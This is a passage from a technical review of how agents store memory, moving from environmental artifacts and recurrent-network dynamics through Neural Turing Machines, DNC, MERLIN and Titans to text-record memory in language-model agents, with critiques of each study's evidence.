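In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) try to define external memory precisely enough to measure it. They call an observation an *artifact* if it guarantees that the agent made another specific observation earlier. In their example, a reader named Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees a folded page, she can be certain she once saw that page unfolded.

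Their main theorem states that an agent can shorten a history that contains an artifact without losing any information about what it will observe next. Let $H$ be a history that includes the earlier observation and its artifact, and $H'$ the same history with the earlier observation deleted. Then

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation. The proof is short. The artifact determines the deleted observation, so anyone who has $H'$ can fill the gap, and filling it adds nothing. With several artifacts that refer to different observations, the agent can delete one observation for each.

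The proof assumes slightly more than the definition does, namely that the artifact also determines when the earlier observation occurred. A folded corner normally doesn't provide that information.

The wall in the T-maze is not an artifact in this strict sense, because the definition requires certainty and the agent without memory walks on the left only about 99% of the time after grass. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave partial information for later work. The definition also describes the environment alone, but a wall on the left is evidence of grass only because this agent goes left after grass.

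Martin and colleagues define *externalised memory* by comparing an environment that contains artifacts with a copy. The copy has the same observations, actions and rewards, but enough added randomness that no observation guarantees anything about an earlier one. An agent externalises memory if agents of the same design, with the same capacity (number of adjustable weights) or less, do worse in the copy. In their experiments, they look for a small learner that does at least as well with artifacts as a larger one does without them.

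### Small learners that can see a path

The experiments use a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell has its own faint random pattern of pixels, which the agent could use to recognise the cell. The agent starts from a fixed place, receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a hidden goal, and then returns to the start. In some versions, the floor has a visible marking, such as the shortest path to the goal.

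The simplest agents estimate the value of each move as a weighted sum of the pixels they see. The smallest has 16 weights per move and sees the 4 by 4 pixels in the middle of its own cell. The largest has 576 and sees nine whole cells. The table shows the average total reward over 30 training runs.

| Marking on the floor | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
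| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, the learner with 16 weights earned more than three times as much as the learner with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the 16-weight learner externalised at most 48 weights per move, the difference between the two learners' weight counts. But a learner without a path needed between 64 and 256 weights to match it, so the path saved between 48 and 240.

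The shortest path helped small neural networks less. A network with three layers of 16 units each earned 4,313 with the path and 3,658 without it.

In the last row of the table, the agent makes the marking itself by leaving a faint trail that gradually disappears. The learner with 256 weights and a trail did significantly better than the learner with 400 weights and no trail, which satisfies the researchers' condition. However, this comparison favours the trail, because without markings the 400-weight learner earned less than the 256-weight one. When both learners had 256 weights, the trail's advantage was 757, only about 1.4 times its standard error. The trail learners earned more at all five sizes, so the trail probably helps, but the evidence is much weaker than for the shortest path.

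### Is it memory, or an easier task?

A painted path could save capacity without storing anything about the agent's past. The path was on the floor before the agent arrived, and it would look the same whatever the agent had done. A learner with 16 weights can follow it using a simple rule, because a few pixels in the middle of the cell show which way the path goes.

The other markings support this reading. With 576 weights, a path leading away from the goal was as useful as the shortest path. Landmarks also helped, even though they don't mark a route to the goal. Martin and colleagues take these results as evidence that the agents do more than follow paths. The simplest explanation is that large, distinctive shapes make places easier to tell apart than faint random patterns do.

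Unlike the T-maze, the task also doesn't require an agent to remember anything within an episode. Each cell has its own pattern and the goal stays in place, so a learner with enough weights can choose the best move from its current view. In the grid, the path replaces knowledge of the layout that the agent would otherwise have to store in its weights.

Martin and colleagues defend the word "memory" with an argument from philosophy. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a person's mind can extend to objects outside the body, and later writers asked what an outside resource must do to count as memory. Martin and colleagues adopt three criteria from that discussion: the resource must improve the agent's decisions, it must be able to change, and some process must select what is relevant. Other researchers have used these criteria to argue that slime moulds remember where they have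 been through the trails they leave behind.

The agent's own fading trail meets all three criteria, if learning counts as the selecting process. The fixed path can't change, so it fails the second. Martin and colleagues suggest that the criteria may need revising, since agents benefited from markings they could read but not write. Another option is to keep the second criterion and call the fixed path a map, which saves the agent effort but doesn't depend on anything the agent has seen or done.

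To separate the two effects of the fading trail, researchers could replace the agent's trail with one recorded from a different agent, which would be just as visible but would not show where this agent has been. Any benefit that remained would come from having marks on the floor, and the rest from the record of the agent's own past. The push in the T-maze works similarly, leaving the walls in place and breaking only their connection with the cue.

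### One system with two parts

If part of an agent's memory is in its surroundings, an explanation of the agent has to include them. Randall Beer has argued this for small simulated creatures since well before the recent work on reinforcement learning. In two talks, both called *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, he proposes analysing brain, body and environment as one system.

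Beer's best-known example is the agent in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best performers, produced a small artificial nervous system that lets the agent catch circular objects and avoid diamond-shaped ones. The agent moves while it senses, so its movements help determine the evidence it uses to decide. Beer analysed the agent using dynamical systems theory to give debates about embodied agents a concrete case.

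In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the paper, Clark praised the modelling as a "tour de force". He also identified Beer's larger aim, which was to show that a dynamical account could also explain behaviour that seems suited to a traditional one, such as telling circles from diamonds. A traditional account would divide that task into parts, such as recognising the shape and then choosing a movement.

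A steering agent that is simple enough to solve by hand shows what an investigator can miss by studying only the network. Let $w$ be the agent's distance from the middle of a corridor. The agent observes $w$, adds it to a fading hidden state $h$, and steers back towards the middle in proportion to $h$:

$$h' = 0.5\,h + w, \qquad w' = w - c\,h.$$

With its observation held at zero, the isolated network has one fixed point, at $h = 0$. Any disturbance halves at every step, so about a millionth of it is left after 20 steps. The world on its own is also uneventful, because an agent that doesn't steer stays at the same distance from the middle.

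Together, they oscillate when $c$ is above about 0.06. The agent weaves from side to side, and the size of the weaving changes by a factor of $\sqrt{0.5 + c}$ per step. After 20 steps, it has shrunk to about 3% of its original size with $c = 0.2$ and about 35% with $c = 0.4$, but with $c = 0.6$ it has grown to 2.6 times its original size. The three cases differ in how strongly the world responds to the agent's actions. The network is identical in all of them, and so are its fixed point and every feature a probe could find in it.

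In the abstract of one of the talks, Beer describes information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical lenses that researchers can apply to any system. He is interested in the different explanations each one provides, and he doesn't think dynamical analysis should replace other kinds. *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (Beer and Williams, 2015) applies both theories to a single evolved agent.

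The T-maze shows how the two accounts differ. An informational account traces the bit about the cue from the tile to the agent's position and then to the turn, and can quantify how much of the bit is left at each stage. A dynamical account describes what keeps the agent at its wall. For example, if an agent always moves towards the nearer wall, its sideways position has two attractors with a boundary in the middle of the corridor, just as the hidden state does in the $\tanh$ unit that stores one bit. The agent returns to its wall after a small push, but a push past the middle flips the bit. Both accounts are needed because the informational one doesn't predict the effect of a push and the dynamical one doesn't link the agent's position to the cue.

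In a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer warns other advocates of the dynamical approach that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak by itself to serve as a scientific theory. Almost anything that changes by a rule is a dynamical system, so calling something one explains nothing until somebody has worked out its particular dynamics.

### A forager in a large world

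Researchers can't write down two simple equations for a large agent in a complicated world, so they record both the agent and the world and look for connections between them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) does this with ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares. It must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and patches of food run out and refill slowly. Every episode has a new landscape. The main agent is a GRU with 512 units.

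A trained agent first explores in loops that begin and end near its starting point, each in a new direction. It then mostly walks directly between places where it has already found food. Agents without recurrence get stuck in small local loops and die much sooner.

To find out how the agents choose where to return, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions by five agents. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more prey. Predators made them slightly less likely to choose a patch. The model fits the choices only modestly better than guessing (a pseudo-$R^2$ of about 0.12, where 0 means no improvement), which leaves much of what determines them unknown.

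Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear decoders to read the agent's position from its hidden state. The decoders estimated positions 50 to 100 steps in the past and in the future more accurately than a baseline based on average movement. The team interprets the decoding of future positions as a sign of planning.

This is weak evidence of planning, because an agent halfway along a direct route to a food patch will probably be further along it in 30 steps, and a decoder could predict that from the agent's present position and direction even if the agent had no plan. A better test would be to predict the future position from those two facts, then check whether adding the hidden state improves the prediction, as Liao and Cao did for past camera images. The researchers also didn't edit the decoded positions to see whether the agent changed its route, which is how the Sokoban studies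 established that the network used its plan. In a later summary, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) accept that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is planning, because one walking towards food may be planning, deciding from moment to moment, or following a simple rule.

The training method also complicates the result. The main agents were trained to predict their position relative to the start, as well as to earn reward. Without the prediction training, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance. The agents also performed worse in large landscapes, but their patterns of movement hardly changed.

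Only a catalogue for the first kind of agent would contain a prominent entry for position, although the two kinds move in similar ways. The second kind may store position in a form that linear decoders miss. It may also find its way partly by recognising lakes, rocks and trees, in which case some of its map is outside the network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues couldn't study that possibility because they couldn't record the landmarks' exact locations. Moving a lake while the agent is elsewhere would be equivalent to the push in the T-maze.

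### Closed loops in the hidden state

Li and colleagues studied agents that do the same task many times in a row. In their mazes, the agent sees only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start, but its hidden state carries over, so it can use what it has learned about the maze. Li and colleagues also trained agents on video games with randomly generated levels. Across these experiments, they used three kinds of recurrent network, including Mamba, and two very different training methods.

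After a few attempts, a trained agent settles into a fixed route. Its hidden state then traces a closed loop, returning to almost the same vector after each episode. The two ends of the loop were about 0.00001 apart. Li and colleagues describe these loops as limit cycles of the joint system of agent and world.

To measure whether a loop is stable, they run the agent twice from almost the same joint state and record the distance $\delta$ between the two runs at each step. The measure is the average growth of that distance on a logarithmic scale:

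$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+k+1}}{\delta_{t+k}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_t}.$$

The intermediate distances cancel, so only the first and the last matter. With the $K = 1{,}000$ steps that Li and colleagues used, a value of $-0.01$ means the gap shrinks by a factor of about 22,000, and $+0.01$ means it grows by the same factor. The values were concentrated below zero for trained agents and were positive for networks with random weights.

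The results for Mamba show why it matters to measure the whole loop between agent and environment. With fixed inputs, a disturbance in a Mamba network's memory always shrinks, whether or not the network has been trained. Yet untrained Mamba agents gave positive values, meaning the disturbance grew. The growth probably came from the environment, because a tiny difference in the state changes one action, and from then on the two runs receive different observations.

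Recovery was slower in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, where the hidden state often wandered for a long time after a disturbance. Li and colleagues point out that enemies and fish in these games move independently of the player, so the agent's observations don't repeat as regularly.

### Does the network oscillate, or does the maze drive it?

A negative $\lambda$ shows that disturbances die out, but it doesn't show that the system is a limit cycle. A state resting at an attracting fixed point would also give a negative value. So would a network that simply follows a repeated input, which is called *entrainment*. Consider the rule

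$$h' = 0.5\,h + x,$$

with an input $x$ that repeats the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0. Wherever the state starts, it soon cycles through 1.07, 0.53, 0.27 and 0.13. It returns to this loop after any disturbance, and $\lambda$ is about $-0.69$. But the rule has no rhythm of its own. Once the pulses stop, the state decays to zero.

A network with a *self-sustained oscillation*, like the sine-wave networks that Sussillo and Barak trained, keeps cycling while its input stays constant. After a push along the loop, an entrained network returns to its original timing relative to the input, whereas a self-sustained oscillator stays permanently ahead or behind because no outside signal corrects its timing. In the oscillator, the gap between two runs therefore neither grows nor disappears, and $\lambda$ is usually close to zero. Values clearly below zero fit entrainment better.

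Most of the other evidence from Li and colleagues also points to entrainment. They prove that a contracting network, in which nearby states move closer together, settles into a loop if its input is periodic. The theorem assumes that the input repeats, so it can't explain why it does. They also linearised a trained network without its input at 50 points around a loop, and found that small disturbances should shrink at every point. This suggests that the hidden state would come to rest if the maze stopped changing. An experimenter could check this by freezing the observation halfway round the loop, and could also lengthen the route slightly to see whether the hidden state's cycle lengthens to match.

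The term "limit cycle" is easier to defend for the agent and maze together. The maze returns the agent to the start when it reaches the goal, not on a timer, so the agent's own actions determine when the cycle repeats. Those actions also produce the observations that drive the network. The resets still explain much of the repetition, since even an agent without a hidden state would repeat itself if it took the same route from the same starting point every time. It is less obvious that the hidden state would also return to the same values each episode, since nothing resets it. In an agent that counted its attempts, for example, it wouldn't, because each episode would end in a different state.

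All of these tasks consist of repeated episodes. Li and colleagues expect that agents in tasks without resets may instead settle at fixed points or behave chaotically, but they haven't tested this.

### Routes in the state, and loops that fail in the world

A single reading of the hidden state can still be very informative. Li and colleagues compared thousands of routes with the average hidden state of the loop that accompanied each one, and similar routes had similar averages. For a Mamba agent in the mazes, distances between routes correlated with distances between averages at 0.95. In the game Jumper, the correlation was 0.85 for Mamba and 0.75 for a GRU. Averaging discards the order in which the state visits the points of the loop, so these correlations are evidence about what the state encodes, not how it moves.

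An intervention confirmed that the agent uses this information. A GRU agent in a new maze usually needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but only about 50 when the researchers started it with a hidden state from an established loop. It still needed about 50 when they randomised everything in that state except the directions that corresponded most closely to the routes. When they randomised only those directions, it needed about 250 again. An investigator could catalogue these directions and use them to implant a route without tracking the state around its loop.

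The catalogue wouldn't show whether a loop can survive in the real maze. Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one complete route and played them repeatedly to a trained network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of these states settled into stable loops, but most of the loops produced the wrong actions. The researchers call these wrong loops ghost orbits (unrelated to the slow points that Sussillo and Barak call ghosts). A ghost orbit lasts only while the recording keeps playing. In the maze, its first wrong action would lead to an observation that isn't in the recording, and the loop would break.

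The several loops under one recording also show that the network retains some memory of where it started. If all its states contracted towards each other, the same observations would eventually produce the same loop from any starting state, and no information from before the recording would remain.

A search for fixed points in the isolated network, with the observation held constant, would miss both the ghost orbits and the working loops. Replaying a recording of changing observations finds both but can't tell them apart. To do that, Li and colleagues had to compare the network's actions at every step with the actions that had produced the recording.

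## Networks that learn to read and write a memory matrix

An agent that follows a wall or leaves a trail uses its surroundings as memory. Designers can instead build a memory into the network and train the two together, so that the network learns what to store and when to look it up. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka gave a neural network, called the *controller*, a matrix of numbers to read and write. Each row of the matrix is called a *slot*.

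This memory looks easier to study than a hidden state. An investigator can decode each slot separately and record a *trace*, a list of how strongly the network read from and wrote to every slot at every step.

### One read and one write

Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, introduced a successor called the Differentiable Neural Computer, or DNC. Its basic way of reading is *content-based addressing*, which finds a slot by what the slot holds:

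1. From its hidden state, the controller computes a key $k$, which is a vector as long as a slot, and a strength $\beta$.
2. It compares the key with the contents $M_i$ of each slot using cosine similarity, $c_i = k\cdot M_i / (\lVert k\rVert \lVert M_i\rVert)$, which lies between $-1$ and 1.
3. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, $w_i = e^{\beta c_i} / \sum_j e^{\beta c_j}$.
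4. It reads the weighted sum of the slots, $r = \sum_i w_i M_i$.

The table shows one read from a memory with three slots, at two strengths.

| Slot | Similarity to the key | Weight at β = 10 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.21 |

At $\beta = 10$ the network retrieves an almost pure copy of slot A, so the trace shows where the information came from. At $\beta = 1$, the lowest value the DNC allows, it retrieves a blend, and an investigator who noted only that A had the highest weight would miss the sources of more than half of the read. Larger memories require larger strengths to concentrate the read on one slot. The DNC's tasks used up to 512 slots, and with $\beta = 1$ a perfect match would get only about 0.5% of the weight if the other 511 slots had a similarity of 0. Giving that slot half the weight would require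 a strength of about 6.2.

Even a sharp trace can mislead, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. If slot B's vector were a hundred times as long as slot A's, B would contribute more than A to the read at $\beta = 10$, despite its weight of 0.02. A more reliable trace would record $w_i\lVert M_i\rVert$ for each slot.

To write, the controller chooses weights $w_i$ over the slots, a vector $e$ of numbers between 0 and 1 to erase with, and a vector $v$ to add:

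$$M_i \leftarrow M_i \odot (1 - w_i e) + w_i v.$$

Suppose a slot contains the number 0.8 and the controller writes $-0.3$ with $e = 1$. If $w_i = 1$, the new number replaces the old one. If $w_i = 0.5$, the slot ends up with 0.25, and nobody could recover either number from this mixture.

Content-based addressing works only if the network already has part of the content it is retrieving. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka point out that some tasks use variables with arbitrary contents, which the network has to find by their location. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) describes how the network computes content-based weights, blends them with its weights from the previous step, and then shifts the result to a neighbouring slot or leaves it in place. If the blend uses only the previous weights, the network can move from slot 3 to slot 4 regardless of the key used for content lookup. Its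 position in the memory is then part of the state it carries from step to step, so an investigator has to track that position to predict the next read. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) separates location from content more cleanly by giving each slot a learned address vector alongside its contents.

The DNC instead records the order in which it wrote to its slots, so it can step forwards or backwards through that order. It also tracks which slots are in use and can write new information to free ones. This allocation doesn't depend on the number of slots, so Graves and colleagues could enlarge the memory without retraining the network.

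### Following a journey on the Underground

Graves and colleagues trained a DNC on random networks of connected points, then tested it on part of the London Underground map. The DNC first received 84 connections, each consisting of a station, the next station and the line between them. It then received a starting station and a series of lines, and had to name the stations along the route. It was right 98.8% of the time on random seven-step journeys. The best LSTM they found averaged 37% on the easiest level of training.

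In one example, the DNC had to trace a journey from Victoria. While receiving the map, it wrote each connection to its own slot, and a linear probe could recover the connection from the slot's contents. While answering, it used two read heads, which are separate sets of read weights. The first stepped through the slots containing the directions, in the order the DNC had written them. The second looked up connections by content. Its last key, decoded in the same way, contained a station and a line but no destination. The slot it matched contained the complete connection, from Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road on the Central line, and so supplied the missing destination.

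This suggests that the network fetches the next direction, combines it with the current station to make a key, looks up the connection and moves to its destination. Neither the memory contents nor the trace would have revealed this on its own. The map slots hold the same connections whichever journey the network has to follow, so listing them doesn't show which one it will read next. That depends on the key, which the controller computes from its hidden state. The trace shows the heads moving between numbered slots, but not that one of those slots contains the connection to Tottenham Court Road.

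Graves and colleagues recorded the slots and weights for this analysis without changing them, so the procedure is still a hypothesis. An investigator could test it by changing the destination in the last slot to Holborn, which should make the network answer Holborn. She could also force the second head to read a different slot, and the network should then answer with the destination stored there.

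The first of these edits needs care because changing a slot's contents can also change how much weight the slot gets when the network reads. Suppose the key is $(1, 0)$, the first slot contains $(1, 0)$, and a second slot has a similarity of 0.8 to the key. At $\beta = 10$, the first slot gets 88% of the weight. If the investigator changes its contents to $(1, 2)$, its similarity falls to 0.45 and its weight to 3%. The network now reads almost entirely from the second slot, and she might wrongly conclude that the first slot's contents never mattered. She can avoid this by holding the read weights at their original values during the edit.

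The evidence is weaker for harder questions about the map. When two stations were four steps apart, the DNC found the shortest route between them 55.3% of the time. A visualisation suggested that it searched outwards from both stations until the two searches met, much as the Sokoban network's plans grow from boxes and goals.

### A plan in the slots of a block puzzle

In another experiment, Graves and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a DNC to move numbered blocks on a board. At the start of an episode, the DNC received several goals, each a list of constraints labelled with a letter. One such constraint was "block 6 below block 2". It was told which goal to carry out only after it had received them all. In the trace, the DNC wrote each goal to a series of slots and later read the slots for the chosen goal.

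The slots also seemed to contain more than the goals. In 800 episodes, the researchers recorded the memory contents just after the DNC had written the goal it would later have to carry out. A linear probe predicted the first move from these contents with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing from how common each move was. They concluded that the network had selected a move and stored it many steps before acting.

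A guess based on frequencies is a weak baseline, because the goal and the board together largely determine a good first move. A probe given only the goal and the board would be a fairer baseline. The agent may also not use the stored move, since it sees the board when it acts and could work out the move again from the constraints. The trace can't show whether the agent uses the stored move, because the DNC would read the same slots either way. An investigator could change the memory contents along the probe's direction for the first move, leave the constraints intact, and see whether the agent made a different move. Graves and colleagues didn't include such an edit in their analysis.

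### What MERLIN retrieves on the way to a goal

*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) introduced MERLIN, an agent for simulated three-dimensional worlds. At each step, MERLIN compresses what it observes into a vector $z_t$ and writes it to a new slot in its memory matrix. A slot's number therefore shows when its memory was written, at least until the matrix is full and MERLIN has to reuse slots. Since the researchers knew where the agent was at each step, they could convert a trace of slots into a map of places.

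One part of MERLIN learns to predict observations and future reward, and a separate policy chooses the actions. Wayne and colleagues also trained an agent that had a similar matrix but made no such predictions, so only reward shaped what it stored. That agent couldn't learn a card-matching game that MERLIN solved, which shows that having a matrix to write to was not enough to produce useful memories.

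In mazes with up to seven rooms, MERLIN's three predictive read heads appeared to specialise. One read memories from places just ahead of the agent, another from around the goal, and a third alternated between places such as doorways near the goal's room. Wayne and colleagues describe this as evidence of hierarchical goal-directed behaviour. When they averaged the positions each head read from, weighted by how strongly it read them, they found a similar division in five trained agents.

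An average position can be misleading when a head reads several places at once. A head that divides its weight equally between the start and the goal has an average position halfway between them, even if it reads nothing from there. This problem affects the comparison across agents but not the example with the doorways. The three heads also belong to the predictive part of MERLIN. The policy has its own read head and receives what these three retrieve only through $z_t$, so they may help MERLIN predict its observations without much affecting where it goes.

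MERLIN's slots have a second half that changes after the first write. It holds a running summary of what happened next:

$$\Big[\,z_t,\;\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{\,t'-t} z_{t'}\Big].$$

In most of the tasks $\gamma$ was 0.96, so half of the summary's weight falls on the next 17 steps, or just over a second. In one task, the agent had to learn which objects gave a positive reward and which a negative one. When it approached an object it had consumed before, its heads mostly read memories of that object. Wayne and colleagues trained two probes to predict the object's value from the slot written on the first approach, one using $z_t$ and the other using the summary. The summary probe was right 93% of the time and the $z_t$ probe 63%. They attribute the $z_t$ probe's better-than-chance accuracy to the agent consuming more good objects than bad ones. The object's appearance can thus help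 the agent find the slot, and the summary then supplies the object's value. An investigator who examined the slot as soon as MERLIN wrote it would miss the value, because the summary is filled in over the steps that follow.

A test in a T-maze examined the policy's own reads. The agent first saw a different object in each arm, then collected apples in a long corridor, and returned to find a copy of one of the objects in a glass box. It had to enter the arm containing that object, although both doors were now closed. The policy's head then read most strongly from a memory of approaching the same object earlier. A probe could also identify the correct arm almost perfectly from the reads of the predictive heads. But Wayne and colleagues excluded failed episodes, so the correct arm was always the one the agent chose. The probe may have detected a remembered location or a choice the agent had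 already made. Failed episodes could help separate the two, because the agent then chooses the arm without the object.

The researchers removed whole components, including the memory, the predictions and the running summary, and each removal made the agent perform worse or learn more slowly. To show that a particular slot caused a particular turn, they would have had to change that slot or its read weight in a trained agent.

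### Reads that carry reward back in time

Reads can also affect what an agent learns. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, simplified MERLIN's design and added a learning rule called Temporal Value Transport to address long delays between actions and rewards. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.96 per step, a reward of 10 points that arrives 450 steps later is worth about a ten-millionth of a point now, so training can hardly connect it to the action that made it possible.

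Their rule makes the connection through memory. Whenever the agent reads with a strength $\beta$ above a threshold at step $t'$, the rule adds a fictitious reward to the earlier steps whose memories it read:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat V_{t'+1}.$$

Here $w_{t'}[t]$ is the read weight on the memory from step $t$, $\hat V$ is the agent's prediction of its future reward, and $\alpha$ is a discount for the transfer. If the agent predicts 10 points and gives a memory half of its read weight, the step that stored the memory gains 4.5 points with $\alpha = 0.9$. The rule doesn't apply to very recent steps, because ordinary learning can handle those.

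In one task, the agent had to find a coloured square in a small maze, collect apples for 30 seconds, and then choose the matching square from four. When each apple was worth five points, only the agent with value transport learned to look for the square. The agent without value transport scored about 4.5. This was slightly better than the 3.25 that the 2019 journal version gives for a random choice, because the agent sometimes saw the square by accident. At the end of the episode, the successful agent mostly read memories from when it had been facing the square.

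A second task shows why a strong read need not influence the agent's next action. In the first room, the agent could pick up a key. It then collected apples and later faced a locked door with a reward behind it. Walking to the door was the best action with or without the key, so the agent didn't need memory to choose it. Yet when it reached the door, it read its memories of the first room, because they helped it predict whether it would receive the reward. In training, those reads carried value back to the moment it picked up the key, and it learned to pick up the key reliably.

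A trace could look much the same in both tasks, with a strong read reaching back more than 30 seconds. If this account is right, erasing the retrieved memory from a trained agent should reduce its choice of squares to chance but leave its walk to the door unchanged. Hung and colleagues recorded the reads of trained agents but didn't make this comparison. They did compare training with and without value transport, which shows that the rule helps the agent learn but doesn't test whether the trained agent uses an individual memory. They also changed the colour of the key, and the agent learned just as easily.

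Some strong reads don't help the agent learn either. Hung and colleagues warn that in tasks without long delays, such reads can reward irrelevant earlier actions, so they added a small penalty to discourage these reads. The transferred rewards also change the meaning of the agent's reward predictions. After training, its predictions early in an episode were higher than the discounted reward it went on to receive, because it had learned to predict the fictitious rewards too. Labelling this feature "expected reward" would therefore be wrong for those steps.

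### Memory written into weights

More recent designs give up separate slots. In *Titans* (2025), Behrouz and colleagues use a small neural network as the memory and keep training it while the whole model runs. For each token, the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and adjusts the memory $\mathcal M$ so that it returns something closer to $v_t$ when given $k_t$:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \lVert \mathcal M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal M_{t-1} + S_t.$$

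The gradient $\nabla$ measures how the memory's weights would have to change to reduce the error, and Behrouz and colleagues treat it as a measure of surprise. $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ control how strongly the model writes, how long earlier changes continue, and how much it forgets. To read, the model gives the memory a query and uses the output.

Suppose the memory is a single weight $m$, which returns $mk$ for a key $k$. It starts at 0, and the model repeatedly stores the value 1 under the key 1, with $\theta = 0.25$, $\eta = 0$ and no forgetting. The weight moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Each repetition changes it less because the error is smaller. MERLIN would instead write each repetition to its own slot.

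Suppose that $\eta = 0.5$ and that the second token has a key of 0, so it produces no gradient. The weight still rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because $S$ carries over half of the previous change. Another memory with the same weight but with $S = 0$ would stay at 0.5. An investigator therefore has to record $S$ as well as the weights, because the weights alone don't distinguish the two memories. In effect, the memory's weights are part of the model's hidden state, while the model's other weights stay constant.

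These memories have no slots to trace. The size of each update shows how much a token changed the memory, but later updates alter the same weights, and each read uses all of them. An investigator can still query the memory with a key and decode the value it returns, but to know what the model will retrieve, she also needs to know which queries it will produce.

The effect of removing the memory depends on how the model uses it. *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies this kind of memory to reinforcement learning from recorded data, describes three arrangements in which the memory supplies extra context for attention, forms a separate layer before attention, or acts as a gate that multiplies attention's output. In the gated version, setting the memory's output to zero would also set the result of attention to zero, so the drop in performance would overstate how much information the memory held.

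*Titans Revisited* (2025) reimplemented the design because the original publication came without code and left several choices unclear. It includes a version without attention to isolate the memory's contribution. Like the removal of MERLIN's components, this compares architectures and does not examine what a trained memory stores. A brief search found no interpretability studies from 2025 or 2026 of memories written into weights at run time, though some may exist.

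One direct test would be to block the update for a single token by setting $\theta_t$ to zero, then ask about that token after it has left the model's attention window, since attention could otherwise supply the answer. If the model could no longer answer, but could still answer when updates for unrelated tokens were blocked instead, the investigator would know that the model had stored the information in the memory's weights and later used it.

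## Stored records in language-model agents

Many language-model agents keep their memory in plain sentences, which a researcher can read without the probe needed for a slot in a memory matrix. Such an agent is a language model that acts for a user over many separate conversations, or sessions. Its weights stay the same and each session starts with an empty context, so anything it uses from earlier sessions must come from a store outside the model. Huang and colleagues group these stores into vector indexes, text records, and structured or hierarchical collections.

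### One fact and four ways to lose it

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, study an open-source memory system called mem0, which works in a loop:

1. Write. After a session, the model extracts facts about the user from the conversation, as full sentences.
2. Manage. For each new fact, a search finds the five most similar records in the store. The model compares the new fact with each of them and chooses to add, update, delete or change nothing.
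3. Retrieve. When the user asks a question, a search finds the five records most similar to it. The search compares vectors that a separate model computes from the texts, so the language model plays no part in it.
4. Read. The model receives the question and the five records, and answers.

Writing, managing and reading are separate calls to the same model, and only text passes between them.

Suppose a user mentions in January that she drives a Honda Civic and asks in June which roof rack to buy. The agent replies that it doesn't know what car she has. An error at any stage could have caused this reply.

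| Stage | What went wrong | Civic in the store in June? | Civic in the final prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The model extracted her holiday plans but not the car | no | no |
| Manage | The model overwrote the car with another fact | no | no |
| Retrieve | The search returned five records about holidays and shopping | yes | no |
| Read | The model received the record and overlooked it | yes | yes |

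In an example from Mao and colleagues, the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, made an error in managing stored records when it replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking. The version with 8 billion parameters left the fact about the car unchanged.

An investigator who knows what the user said in January can find the faulty stage by checking the logs to see whether the Civic was among the extracted facts, stayed in the store, and reached the final prompt. Nobody can check a raw hidden state this way. But she can't tell from the logs why the model overwrote the record of the car, or whether a record in the prompt affected the answer, since the model might have given the same answer without it. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of the facts that the store should contain.

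### Tracing features through each stage

To find out what the model computes during each call, Mao and colleagues traced circuits in four Qwen-3 models. In each layer of these transformers, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each token's vector separately. The researchers replaced every MLP with a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. Each transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few of the 163,840 features in that layer's dictionary.

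Each test prompt covered one operation and stopped just before the informative word. The manage prompt, for example, contained an old record and a new fact and stopped where the model had to choose between add, update, delete and none. For each operation in each model, the researchers took 200 prompts that the model handled correctly. They kept the attention patterns fixed, calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the predicted word, and looked for features that recurred across prompts.

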